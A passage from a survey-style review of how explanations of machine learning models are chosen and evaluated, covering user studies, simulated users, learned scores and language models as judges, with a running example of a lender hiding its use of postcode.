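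1. Train 500 decision trees with randomly varied settings, and reject any below the accuracy threshold.
2. Give participants a quiz of eight questions about one tree. Each question shows the tree and the feature values of one case, and the participant predicts the tree's output.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to the average response times. It estimates the time for every untested tree, and the uncertainty of that estimate, from the times for trees that rely on similar features.
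4. Test the tree with the lowest value of μ − κσ next, then return to step 3. Here μ is the estimated time, σ is its uncertainty and κ is a setting, which Lage and colleagues set to 1.

Suppose the estimate is 20 seconds for one tree, with an uncertainty of 2, and 22 seconds for another, with an uncertainty of 6. Subtracting the uncertainty gives 18 and 16, so the method tests the second tree. Its estimate is slightly slower, but it has a better chance of being very fast. If it turns out to be slow, the estimates for similar trees rise and the search moves elsewhere.

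Nobody could read a whole neural network, so the method fits a small tree to the network's behaviour around each input and would time people as they use that tree. Lage and colleagues tried this version only in simulations.

Those simulations used four proxies: the number of nodes, the number of features used, the average path length and the average number of different features on a path. The researchers treated one proxy as the truth and used it to rank the model that scored best on another. Some of these models ranked very badly. Computing the right proxy on a small sample of inputs could also work better than computing the wrong one accurately. This supports using a few noisy measurements from people, provided that what researchers measure in people is closer to the real goal than a computed proxy is.

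When each proxy was used in place of human response times, ten rounds of the search found better models than ten random picks. But random picking is a weak baseline, because ten random trees out of 500 have only about an 18% chance of including one of the best ten.

Lage and colleagues then ran the search with people on two datasets. Response times fell as the search went on. The search reached trees with the fewest nodes and shortest paths for predicting whether mushrooms were poisonous, and trees with the fewest features for predicting income from census data. It had no access to these proxy scores, so the results suggest that the best proxy depends on the dataset.

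At the end, participants took quizzes on two trees that scored best on proxies, and they were about as fast as on the trees the search had found. So the search didn't improve on a well-chosen proxy, but it didn't require anyone to know in advance which proxy to choose.

The evidence is limited, however. Nine people took part in the mushroom experiment and seven in the census experiment, all of them graduate students or postdocs in machine learning, and no difference was statistically significant. The search was run once for each dataset, so it might have ended with different kinds of trees by chance. Practice could also have made people faster on later trees. To check this, one person took the same quiz ten times and became about 2 seconds faster, a small change compared with the differences between trees.

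A pilot on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, was too noisy to use. People took an average of 31.6 seconds on a tree with medium paths (33 people) and 30.9 seconds on one with long paths (24 people). Given the reported standard errors, either tree could plausibly have taken about 7 seconds longer than the other. A full run with samples of this size would have cost around $1,000. The graduate students gave more consistent results partly because the same students answered questions about every tree, which is hard to arrange on a crowdsourcing site.

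The score also leaves out whether people's predictions are correct. Accuracy was above 85% in the main experiments, so careless answers were probably not a serious problem there. But a method that rewards speed could select a tree that people read quickly and incorrectly. Response time is also a stand-in for performance on the reader's actual task, and Lage and colleagues say researchers could replace it with a measure from another task, such as finding errors.

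### Letting people mark what is relevant

In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked people directly which parts of an explanation mattered. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from a language model that was right about 85% of the time. The study highlighted the ten words that contributed most to the model's prediction, according to LIME.

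People first gave their views on ten sample reviews. A small statistical model learned from these answers to predict which other words they would consider relevant. In later reviews, the system greyed out highlighted words that it predicted people would find irrelevant, such as "this" or "to".

In their first study of 118 participants, the researchers collected views in two ways. One group wrote down the words they considered important, and another agreed or disagreed with each word the model had used. A control group gave no views and saw the original highlighting. Everyone then judged the same 20 reviews, and the model was wrong on half of them.

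Both groups who had given their views found the AI more useful than the control group did and reported understanding it better, but they also found the task more mentally demanding. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in over-reliance (how often people agreed with the model when it was wrong). Errors were concentrated in two of the 20 reviews, so the result may depend heavily on which reviews the researchers used.

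In the second study, 161 new participants gave no views of their own. The system used the majority opinion of the people who had critiqued the model's words in the first study. Half of the participants saw randomly chosen reviews, with these results:

| | Original highlighting | Selective highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was right | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |
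| Overall accuracy | 74.6% | 81.8% |

The first row follows from the overall agreement rates that Lai and colleagues report. Nearly all the improvement came from reviews the model got wrong, which the researchers had deliberately made more common. If the model were wrong 15% of the time, its normal error rate, the same agreement rates would give participants an accuracy of about 88% with the original highlighting and 91% with the selective version. The other half of participants saw the 20 reviews from the first study, and selective highlighting again brought no improvement.

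Participants may have done better because the highlighting reflected the panel's judgement rather than because they understood the model, which raises a question about the highlighting's faithfulness. When the model was wrong, greying out words raised the share of remaining highlights that pointed to the correct answer from 35.9% to 43.5%. The panel knew which words indicate a good or bad film, and using that knowledge removed some of the words behind the model's mistakes. Participants reported understanding the model better, but the study didn't test whether they could predict its outputs.

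Lai and colleagues suggest a more favourable interpretation, that the grey words are informative because they show where the model relied on something people would ignore. The words can show this only if they stay visible. The study didn't compare greying words out with removing them, so we cannot tell from it how much readers used the grey words.

Relevance is also only one reason to select a feature. Lai and colleagues suggest selecting surprising features for someone debugging a model, and changeable features for someone who wants a different decision. If a lender asked its loan officers which features are relevant to repayment, they might well choose income and savings, and the system would grey out postcode. An auditor would instead have to ask which features could make a decision unfair.

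### Tools for browsing models

With Rashomon sets, people can choose among whole models. Rudin and colleagues argue that users are rarely satisfied with the first interpretable model they see, because they can see its flaws. With ordinary methods, a data scientist must define and solve a new optimisation problem for each objection, which Rudin and colleagues call the interaction bottleneck. If the good models have already been found, users can filter them immediately.

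*TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) is a tool for choosing among decision trees. It arranges the trees in a circular chart, with the first question in each tree on the inner ring and later questions on the outer rings. A segment is larger if more trees contain that sequence of questions. Users can click a segment to see only the trees within it, filter by accuracy, height or features, open several trees side by side, and save a tree with a note on why they chose it.

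More than half of the 1,365 trees for COMPAS begin with a question about prior crimes, and every tree in the set uses prior crimes somewhere. Only 33 use neither age nor sex, and the filter finds them immediately. Those 33 may still be unfair, because a feature such as prior crimes may also carry information about age.

*GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) lets users change a model instead of only picking one. It works with generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. In one example, doctors smooth the curve for the risk of dying from pneumonia so that it rises gradually between the ages of 81 and 87. The tool shows how each edit changes the model's performance and which patients it affects. It also keeps a history in which users can record their reasons and undo changes.

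Evidence that these tools improve people's choices is limited. The two scenarios for TimberTrek use real data but imaginary users. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) reports very positive feedback on GAM Changer from two workshops for physicians, and says that a large hospital will use an adapted version of an edited sepsis model. But the two physicians who edited the models belonged to the research team. Rudin and colleagues claim that people can easily explore hundreds of millions of models if a tool organises them well. Some of these researchers helped to build TimberTrek, and neither tool's evaluation involved anything close to that many models.

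More recent studies have involved outside experts, but in very small numbers. *VAR* (Iin, 2025) plotted each model as a coloured point so that developers could compare models on several measures at once. Five experts tried to narrow down a Rashomon set with their usual numerical methods and then with the plots. They praised the plots for saving time and revealing patterns, but the study doesn't report how long the experts took or whether they chose better models. All five also used the plots second, after already working on the task.

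*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for comparing explanations of a single model. The tool shows three attribution methods side by side, along with the number of rules that involve each range of a feature's values. In a credit dataset, the three methods agreed about the effect of having other instalment plans, but the rules suggested the opposite effect. Such conflicts need careful reading because rule counts and attributions measure different things. For example, a question deep in a tree may appear in many rules but affect very few cases.

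Three experts tried the tool on weather data. All three agreed that they could tell which features drove the predictions and that the tool would help them avoid trusting a model too much. Only one agreed that they understood why the model made a prediction, and the other two were unsure. The meteorologist, who knew the data best but had less experience with explanation methods, found it harder to relate the rules to the attributions. Choosing among explanations may therefore require knowing the methods as well as the subject.

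### When people choose badly

People may reject an accurate explanation because it is unfamiliar. In Lai and colleagues' first study, participants tended to disagree with any highlighted word that pointed against the overall sentiment of the review, even if its colour correctly marked it as contrary evidence. A positive review can contain the word "boring", and a faithful explanation may need to show that the word lowered the score. The researchers found these objections too unreliable for training, so they used only the words people approved of, plus random words as examples of irrelevant ones.

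Preferring familiar explanations is particularly harmful when the model is faulty. *Explain to Question not to Justify* (Biecek and Samek, 2024) discusses medical images, where researchers sometimes judge an explanation by whether it highlights the tumour an expert has marked. If it highlights something else, the explanation may be wrong, or the model may be using the wrong part of the image. In the second case, someone who picks an explanation because it highlights the tumour would miss the model's fault. Editing tools create a related problem. A jump in risk at a certain age may be noise, as the doctors assumed, but it could also reflect a real change in how hospitals treat patients of that age.

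People can also favour an explanation for reasons unrelated to its usefulness. In Lai and colleagues' first study, people who had given their own views rated the AI as more useful. In the second, people saw highlighting based on other people's views and no longer rated the AI as more useful, even though their decisions on random reviews improved. The higher ratings in the first study therefore probably came from having contributed their own views. Similarly, Buçinca and colleagues found that people making real decisions preferred the explanations with which they caught fewer errors.

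An explanation can seem more convincing when it gives more reasons. Miller cites a study in which people explaining why "Fred" went to a restaurant rated "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" above "Fred was hungry", although two conditions together cannot be more probable than either one alone. If readers judge explanations of models in the same way, they may prefer an explanation with an extra reason even when that reason is doubtful.

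Different people also choose different explanations. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that Miller describes, people read about a fatal crash and completed a sentence beginning "if only". Those who imagined being related to the man who died tended to change something he did, such as taking an unusual route home, while those who took the perspective of the other driver's family more often changed something that driver did. Biecek and Samek point out that the same explanation may benefit a layperson, a radiologist and an AI developer in completely different ways. Lage and colleagues cite a case where doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones.

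A vote doesn't always resolve such disagreements. Suppose three people rank three true explanations of the refused loan:

| Reader | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Income | Savings | Postcode |
| Debt adviser | Savings | Postcode | Income |
| Auditor | Postcode | Income | Savings |

Two of the three prefer income to savings, two prefer savings to postcode, and two prefer postcode to income. Whichever explanation the lender shows, a majority would prefer another one. Even when a vote has a clear winner, the winning explanation may leave out what a minority needs. For example, an auditor who needs to see postcode would always be outvoted on a panel with ten applicants.

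The most serious problem arises when the person choosing benefits from a particular answer. Lai and colleagues raise this briefly, asking how regulators could stop developers from deliberately misrepresenting users when they choose a panel. The same problem affects almost every choice described so far, and the chooser may not need to say anything false. Suppose the lender wants to hide its use of postcode and explains the score by comparing the applicant with someone from the same area who has no income or savings:

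| Comparison | Income | Savings | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with 0 on every feature | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Someone with no income or savings but the same postcode | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Both rows are accurate. In the second, the lender has hidden postcode by choosing a foil with the same postcode, so it contributes nothing.

The lender can also exploit disagreement between attribution methods by running several and showing reviewers only the explanation it prefers. Suppose it runs six methods, each with a 30% chance of ranking postcode below the features that reviewers check. If these outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one method ranks postcode that low is 1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%. Real methods are often related, so the true chance would usually be lower, but a reviewer who sees one explanation cannot tell how many the lender discarded.

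### Ways to improve the choice

Asking people to critique an explanation seems to work better than asking them to write one from scratch. In Lai and colleagues' first study, people who critiqued the model's words approved an average of 51.9 different words, while those who wrote their own list gave 11.1. None of the ten words people wrote most often suggested a bad film, and the resulting system sometimes greyed out "best" and "like". The disadvantage of critique for auditing is that people can only respond to what the explanation already includes, so nobody will be asked about postcode if it isn't on the list.

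A panel can choose so that individual readers don't have to. The second study supports this for film reviews, where most people agree about what words mean, but Lai and colleagues doubt that a panel could decide which changes an applicant could realistically make. Those changes depend on personal circumstances, so each applicant needs to choose.

Lai and colleagues suggest asking experts instead of ordinary users when the experts know which features ought to matter. They also recommend keeping unselected features visible, for example in grey, and adding highlights to the full explanation when faithfulness is critical. This would protect an auditor better than removing features, although a reader in a hurry may still ignore anything in grey.

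Researchers can avoid choosing an explanation for its appeal by having people use each candidate and choosing the one with the best results, as Lage and colleagues did with response times. They recommend running such studies with the model's eventual users, who are likely to be more patient and to know the task better than crowdworkers. The advice is sound, but their experiments didn't test it, since the participants were machine learning researchers answering questions about mushrooms and incomes.

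Showing several explanations together makes it harder for an interested party to present only the most flattering one. The three experts who tried XALIGN thought it would make them more cautious, but the study didn't measure whether it did. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues note that agreement between the explanations doesn't show that the model is correct or fair. Agreement is also less reassuring if the lender decides which methods appear, because the lender can choose ones that all use the same convenient comparison.

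The notes in TimberTrek and the edit history in GAM Changer give auditors a record of what someone chose and why. Neither study tested whether keeping such a record changes people's choices, and a lender could choose for one reason and record a more respectable one. A stronger safeguard would be to let the auditor choose the comparison, or to make the lender commit to a method and comparison before seeing any results. The lender could then no longer search for an explanation that leaves postcode out.

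## Simulated users and learned judges

Studies with people are too slow to repeat for every candidate explanation. Lage and colleagues, for example, could time people on only a few of their 500 trees. Some researchers therefore build programs to stand in for the participants.

| Stand-in | What it does | Human data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user | Tries to do the reader's task with the help of the explanation | None to run, but a user study to confirm the result |
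| Score learned from ratings | Predicts how people would rate the explanation | Ratings of many explanations by many people |
| Language model as judge | Rates the explanation by following written instructions | None to run, but ratings to check it against |

A simulated user tests whether an explanation contains the information a task requires. Learned judges predict people's opinions, so at best they measure plausibility.

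### Training a program to do the reader's task

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, introduced a method called SimEvals, which has three steps:

1. Collect examples of what a participant would see, such as a case and its explanation, along with the right answer to the participant's question.
2. Train a machine learning model on these examples to answer the question.
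3. Test it on new examples. Its accuracy is the explanation method's score.

To find an explanation method for the auditor, for example, a researcher could build many lending models, only some of which use postcode, and train a program to tell from the explanations which ones do. The researcher would then repeat this for each explanation method and test the best ones in a study with people.

Chen and colleagues compared SimEvals with people on three tasks. The human results come from an earlier study for the first task and from new studies, with 20 people per explanation method, for the other two. The SimEvals results are for the largest training set or, in the last task, the largest number of cases shown at once.

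| Task | Explanation | Program's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | Anchors (if-then rules) | 94% | 76% |
| | None | 89% | 71% |
| Say whether raising a feature would raise the output | LIME | 99.7% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | Generalised additive model | 64% | 46% |
| | None | 60% | 49% |
| Detect an error in the training data | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
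| | Generalised additive model | 100% | 64% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | None | 67% | 41% |

The program identified the methods that helped people most in every task. Its results also showed that the best method depends on the task, since LIME was best for the second task and the least useful explanation for the third. But people were much less accurate than the program, and Chen and colleagues warn that small differences between the program's scores may not hold for people.

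The second task suggests one reason, which is that a trained program can learn to ignore a misleading sign on a SHAP value, while a person may keep trusting it. The program did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, and people did slightly worse, although the difference for people was not statistically significant. The sign can mislead because it doesn't show whether raising the feature would raise the output. If an applicant's savings are below the baseline, they contribute negatively to the score, yet saving more would still raise it.

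A program can also use patterns that no person would notice. Suppose a faulty method reports income's contribution as 3.001 when the lender uses postcode and 3.000 when it doesn't. The program could learn to detect every use of postcode, while the explanations would all look the same to the auditor. SimEvals is therefore more useful for ruling out explanations than for approving them. If a well-trained program can't do the task with an explanation, people probably can't either, unless they know something the program doesn't.

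### A simulated user with human limits

Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, made their simulated user deliberately less capable. They also compared properties of explanations, such as sparsity, instead of methods such as LIME. A study that finds LIME best doesn't show why it was best, so it is little help in choosing a method for a new task. Their pipeline, XAIsim2real, has six parts:

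1. **Properties.** They chose faithfulness, sparsity and robustness.
2. **Tasks.** The user has to detect whether a model relied on a forbidden feature, answer "what if" questions (counterfactual simulation) or predict the model's output (forward simulation).
3. **Simulated user.** This is a decision tree that asks at most two questions and learns from ten examples. It rounds every number to one significant figure, so 3.001 and 3.000 both become 3.
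4. **Model to explain.** They wrote simple functions for which the properties conflict.
5. **Explanations.** For each property, they looked for the most faithful explanation that has it.
6. **Validation.** They tested the most promising results with people.

A second version of the simulated user represents people with little time or patience by adding up only the two largest contributions when it predicts an output. In the loan example, the applicant's neighbour has contributions of 3.0, 1.6 and 0.4, which total 5.0, just enough for approval. The limited user would get 4.6 and might predict a refusal.

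One of the functions has a steady trend with small ups and downs, like a lender's scores that generally rise with income but dip slightly within some narrow income bands. For an applicant in one of those dips, the locally faithful explanation is that more income lowers the score. A robust explanation describes the overall upward trend, which is more useful to someone asking about a large pay rise.

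The simulation covered 18 combinations of task, function and simulated user, and the type of explanation made a difference in ten of them. Nofshin and colleagues tested four of these with people. They recruited 287 participants, of whom 156 passed the comprehension checks, leaving about ten for each type of explanation in each task. The tasks were about the health of imaginary aliens, which Lage and colleagues also used in their test of complexity. Participants practised on ten cases and answered questions about thirty more.

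| Task | Prediction from the simulation | All participants | Better-scoring half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a forbidden feature | Faithful explanations are best | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Answer "what if" questions | Robust explanations are best | Clearly better only than sparse ones | Confirmed |
| Predict the output | Faithful and sparse explanations are equally good and better than the rest | Faithful ones clearly better only than ones both sparse and robust | Confirmed for faithful explanations but not fully for sparse ones |
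| Predict the output under time pressure | Sparse explanations are best | No significant differences | Sparse ones better than faithful ones |

The simulation predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanation types. Seven were significant among all participants and 13 among the better-scoring half. No result clearly contradicted the simulation.

The evidence is strongest for auditing, where faithful explanations beat every alternative among all participants. The finding that sparsity matters more when people can spend less effort depends on the better-scoring half. It is reasonable to analyze this group separately, because some participants seemed to have worked out how to use the explanation while others were guessing. But selecting people by their results can create a difference where the averages show none. Suppose everyone scores 50% with one explanation, while with another, half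 of the participants score 40% and the other half score 60%. The averages are equal, but comparing only the better half of each group would favor the second explanation, 60% to 50%.

The test questions also favoured the predictions, because Nofshin and colleagues mainly chose cases that the simulated user had got right with the predicted best explanation and wrong with others. This selection makes a real effect easier to detect in a small study, but it probably makes the effect look larger than it would be in ordinary use.

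Participants' written strategies show where they differed from the simulated user. In the forbidden-feature task, people did better than the simulation because they tended to check whether the feature's number was exactly zero. The simulation, a decision tree, missed small effects because it had learned a higher cut-off that fitted the ten examples equally well. Other participants did worse than they could have, for example by checking whether the forbidden feature had the smallest number instead of whether it had any effect.

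The simulation could also make correct predictions for the wrong reason. Robust explanations hardly changed from case to case, so some people stopped reading them and worked out the aliens' health rules from the practice cases. These people did well on "what if" questions, but the explanations contributed little to their success. A lender couldn't count on the same benefit if its model were too complicated for people to learn from examples.

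### Language models as participants

A language model can read the same instructions as a person, which avoids the work of training a new program for every task. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested 14 models that can read both text and images on adaptations of five earlier user studies. They tested only whether the models ranked explanations in the same order as people, not whether the models got the same scores.

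A model can get the order right even if its scores are far too high. Let μ be people's average result with an explanation and ε the model's error, so the model's average is μ + ε. The model is certain to rank explanations i and j correctly if

|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|

In one of the five studies, people learned to make predictions about blood alcohol. They were right 63.6% of the time after seeing counterfactual explanations and 61.4% after seeing causal ones. A model that scored 20 points too high with both would still rank counterfactual explanations first. But if it scored 17 points too high with counterfactual explanations and 20 points too high with causal ones, its averages would be 80.6% and 81.4%, which would reverse the order. As with SimEvals, simulated participants are most reliable when the difference between explanations is large.

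In another of the studies, 70 healthcare professionals were asked to improve a model using one of three explanation dashboards. Twelve of the 14 language models ranked the dashboards in an order that correlated positively with the human results, but only five did so reliably when Kenny and colleagues resampled the data. Half of the possible orders of three dashboards correlate positively, so a single model could easily get this result by chance. Twelve out of 14 would be unlikely by chance if the models were independent, but several come from the same company and probably make similar mistakes.

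Language models also bring their own knowledge. They have probably read the standard formula for blood alcohol, so Kenny and colleagues replaced the data with invented features called x1, x2 and so on. This stops a model from recalling the answer, but it also changes the task, because people could use what they knew about drinking. Renaming features does less to prevent the shortcut described in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, in which a language model predicts the output without using the explanation. Running the same test without explanations would at least show how well the model predicts on its own.

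### Learning a score from people's ratings

Liedeker and colleagues had little success predicting people's ratings from combinations of fixed scores. A learned score can use the explanation itself, and so might pick up qualities that the fixed scores miss. How well it works on new explanations and new readers depends on the ratings used to train it:

| Data | Explanations rated | People who rated them |
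|---|---|---|
| PASTA (image models) | About 21,000 | 24 |
| REX (football shots) | 1,050 | 149 |
| CounterEval (counterfactuals) | 30 | 196 |

PASTA covers a wide variety of explanations, but a score trained on it could reflect the tastes of 24 people rather than those of people in general. CounterEval precisely measures what people thought of 30 counterfactuals, but its ratings are much less useful for predicting what they would think of a new one.

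*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* introduced PASTA, which includes explanations from 20 methods. Some highlight parts of an image, and others list concepts such as "fur" that contributed to the prediction. Raters answered six questions, including whether an explanation was easy to understand and whether it matched how they would explain the image themselves. Five people rated each explanation, for a total of about 633,000 answers.

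The PASTA-score predicts these answers by using an existing image-and-text model to convert the explanation into a list of numbers, which a small neural network trained on the ratings turns into a score. Highlighting goes in as a picture laid over the original image, and concepts go in as a sentence, so the score can compare kinds of explanation that most formulas cannot. The researchers kept the test images and explanation methods out of the training data, which makes it a fair test of whether the score works for new methods.

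But the score doesn't take into account how the model behaves. If a model recognises dogs by the grass around them, an explanation that wrongly highlights the dog will probably score better than one that correctly highlights the grass. The researchers suggest using the score alongside a measure of faithfulness, which would help expose such errors. Another problem is that the training target is the most common of the five ratings. If two people rate an explanation 1 and the others rate it 3, 4 and 5, the score is trained to predict 1, although most of the raters found the explanation acceptable.

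### Withholding explanations that people would reject

*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* presents REX, a method that withholds both a model's prediction and its explanation when the explanation's score is too low, so that a person can make the decision instead. The score comes from a classifier trained on people's judgements of similar explanations. Its inputs are the feature attribution and the attribution's computed faithfulness and stability.

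REX can get more labelled examples from each judgement if raters also mark the features they think are wrong. Suppose a rater approves an explanation overall but objects to its number for savings. REX creates copies of the explanation with that number slightly changed and labels them as good too, since the rater's approval evidently didn't depend on it.

To test REX on real ratings, the researchers trained a model to predict whether a football shot would result in a goal. They recruited people who knew the sport and had five of them judge each explanation. They then measured how often a score ranked a good explanation above a poor one, where 0.5 is chance.

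| Basis for rejecting | Result |
|---|---|
| REX | 0.64 |
| A version of PASTA adapted to numerical data | 0.53 |
| How unusual the explanation is | 0.49 |
| How uncertain the prediction is | 0.46 |
| How unusual the shot is | 0.39 |

REX did best, but it would still put the poor explanation first in more than a third of pairs. The real task is probably harder, because the researchers had removed explanations on which the raters disagreed. The 0.39 in the bottom row means that people tended to prefer the explanations of unusual shots, so rejecting the most ordinary shots would have scored 0.61, almost as high as REX. Nobody would have known to do this without the ratings, but the similar score suggests that REX may have learned something fairly simple.

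REX scored between 0.67 and 0.99 on five other datasets. Those results are less informative about people because the judgements were simulated. An explanation counted as good if it was faithful and stable enough, and if it broadly agreed with a list of features that ought to matter. REX received the faithfulness and stability scores as inputs.

Rejection could also make an audit harder. If raters disliked explanations that mention postcode, REX would learn to withhold them and pass those applications to a loan officer. This might protect the applicants, but an auditor who saw only the remaining explanations would conclude that postcode hardly mattered. The auditor would need to see the rejected explanations too.

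### Rating features before there is an explanation

In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) collected ratings before training the model. People rated how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one about customers leaving a telecoms company and the other about detecting smokers from medical measurements. Each feature received about 30 ratings. Feature ratings take less work to collect than ratings of explanations because a dataset has far fewer features than possible explanations. Researchers can also reuse feature ratings when the model changes.

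The method finds the eight or nine features that best predict the outcome, then keeps the five that people understand best. For comparison, the researchers trained a second model on the five most predictive features. In the medical data, the method chose age and weight where the second model used a liver enzyme and a kidney measurement. The two models had almost the same balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the two outcomes), at 75.5% and 75.4% for the medical data and 75.3% and 75.4% for the telecoms data.

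When people rated the explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50, those with more understandable features scored only 1.0 points higher for telecoms and 0.1 points higher for medicine, and neither difference was statistically significant. Another 60 people saw the explanations in pairs and chose the one they understood better. They had an estimated 64.5% chance of choosing the version with more understandable features for telecoms and 71.6% for medicine.

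Rossberg and colleagues suggest that direct comparison is more sensitive than rating. This is plausible because people differed widely in how generously they rated. But both tests measured whether people felt they understood, not whether they could predict the model's output. The paired explanations also described different models, so the result doesn't show how to explain an existing model better.

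Choosing features this way could make the explanation clearer but the model less fair. Most people understand "postcode" better than "debt-to-income ratio", so if both predicted repayment well, a lender using this method might keep postcode and drop the ratio.

### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can rate explanations without being trained on ratings, much as language models score the labels of sparse autoencoder features. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) tested this on CounterEval. People rated the counterfactuals in CounterEval on eight qualities, including feasibility, fairness and trust, according to *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025).

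The language models had to sort people's average ratings into three categories. Without being shown any examples, GPT-4 was right 63% of the time in one test and Llama 3 70B 59% of the time in another. Both did much better than the 33% expected from guessing, but they still misplaced more than a third of the ratings. The first test had only six items for each quality, too few to show which qualities a language model judges well.

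*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 as a judge on a much larger scale. The model produced 17,252 evaluations of explanations from five methods, including SHAP, LIME and a counterfactual method called DiCE. In each evaluation, it took the role of a developer, data scientist, manager or end user and scored the explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, actionability and faithfulness. No method scored highest on every quality. For example, SHAP scored highest on faithfulness and DiCE on actionability.

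The check against people was far smaller. Forty-eight people rated six explanations of a single telecoms customer, and the main comparison used the four that contained only text. These were rated on eight qualities, which gave 32 pairs of average ratings with a rank correlation of 0.69.

That figure is weak evidence that the judge can choose between explanations. If people and the judge both give every explanation about 6 for clarity and 3 for actionability, their marks will correlate strongly across the two qualities, even if they disagree completely about which explanation is clearer. The judge's marks did show a gap of about this size, averaging 5.7 for clarity and 2.9 for actionability across the whole study.

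The correlations within each quality are closer to what a researcher needs, but each is calculated from only four explanations, so a correlation of 0.8 or more would occur by chance one time in six. The correlations range from 1.00 for simplicity and transparency to −0.89 for actionability, where the judge ranked the explanations in almost the reverse of people's order. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call these results exploratory and recommend using the judge for screening, not to replace people.

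The roles are also untested, because the comparison with people averaged over all four. The judge gave much lower marks for simplicity as an end user than as a developer, which seems reasonable, but the comparison doesn't show whether real managers or developers would agree with the marks it gave in their roles.

The faithfulness marks need the most caution. The judge was given the explanation, the prediction and some background, but it couldn't run the model. If the lender left postcode out of an explanation, the judge couldn't tell. For SHAP and LIME, its faithfulness marks were almost unrelated to MoRF, the removal test, with a correlation of −0.13. They correlated much more strongly with three measures of stability, at 0.66 to 0.75, but a stable explanation can still be wrong.

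The judge's faithfulness marks may reflect the reputation of the method behind each explanation. The judge's instructions named the method, and the choice of method accounted for about 87% of the variation in the marks. SHAP was generally more stable than LIME and also got higher marks. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the correlation between the marks and stability. Two other language models gave broadly similar results, but they were probably trained on the same praise of SHAP. Swapping the method names in the instructions would show how much the marks depend on the name alone.

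## When to optimise a score and when to let people choose

Simulated users and learned judges also produce scores, so someone still has to decide whether to choose an explanation by its score. Optimising a score is justified if the reader's task is fixed, researchers have validated the score on similar users, the search stays close to the explanations tested in that validation, and someone can detect errors.

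### Testing the conditions on cases

A task is fixed if someone can say in advance what success would be. Kenny and colleagues define a measure of success for each of five purposes, such as improving a model or teaching someone a subject. For advice to a rejected loan applicant, the measure is

value of the advice = average of (follows × benefit)

Here "follows" is 1 if an applicant acts on the advice and 0 otherwise. Suppose 20% of applicants would manage to raise their income by 0.2 and 50% their savings by 0.6, and the loan is worth £1,000 to each recipient. Advice about income is then worth £200 per applicant and advice about savings £500, even though the income change is smaller and so scores better on proximity. A lender that knows what applicants do after a refusal could optimise this measure directly, but the auditor has no equivalent formula for "anything unfair".

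A fixed task can still be the wrong one. Kenny and colleagues suggest measuring engagement with film recommenders, for example by interaction time, but a confusing explanation could also keep people on the page longer.

The second condition, validation on similar users, requires deciding which users are similar. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing tasks by how much time people have, how much they know, and whether they need to understand one case or the whole model. By these criteria, preventing a medical error at the bedside resembles spotting inappropriate language on social media, because both involve a quick decision about one case. The criteria are hypotheses. Schuff and colleagues warn that a score validated on high-school students might not suit researchers.

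*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* recommends using standard scores only to debug explanations, because they did not predict fraud reviewers' clarity or confidence. The paper did not test whether the scores predict correct decisions case by case. But no type of explanation reliably changed accuracy, so banks do not yet have evidence that optimising a score would help their fraud analysts.

Running a user study isn't enough either. Suh and colleagues found that many of the studies they counted asked little more than "Do you think this is explainable?" or compared a new method with an obviously bad one.

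The question-answering leaderboard shows why a search should stay near the explanations that people have tested. Schuff and colleagues included an artificial system that gave the reference answers and supporting sentences, so its joint F1 was a perfect 1.00, but people rated seven of the ten real systems as more usable. When the artificial system instead gave every sentence from all ten articles as its explanation, joint F1 fell to 0.12, but usability was 0.86, compared with 0.83 for the reference supporting sentences. With five raters per system, the order of these usability ratings is uncertain, but raising joint F1 from 0.12 to 1.00 brought no visible improvement in usability.

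The number of candidates in a search gives a rough idea of whether the best score will fall outside the range tested with people. In a validation study of 30 random explanations, the highest score will be about 2.0 standard deviations above average if scores are normally distributed. The best of 20 new candidates averages 1.9, which is within that range, but the best of 1,000 averages 3.2, which is probably outside it.

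Errors are easiest to detect when the task exposes them. In one of the studies that Kenny and colleagues adapted, healthcare professionals used explanations to edit a model's training data and then retrained the model. If an explanation was unhelpful, the model's accuracy would not improve. A dashboard combining two kinds of explanation did significantly better than either kind alone.

The auditor gets no such signal, because an explanation that omits postcode looks complete. A regulator could create one by building test models that secretly use postcode and checking whether the explanations reveal it. If a method misses 10% of such cases, 29 tests have a 95% chance of exposing at least one miss.

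### Where people need to choose

Some goals cannot be fully specified, even in principle. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of scientific understanding, since nobody can state completely what counts as knowledge. They also note that two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction, may conflict, and people then have to settle the conflict case by case. A person who sees several candidate explanations can recognise a useful one without first defining usefulness.

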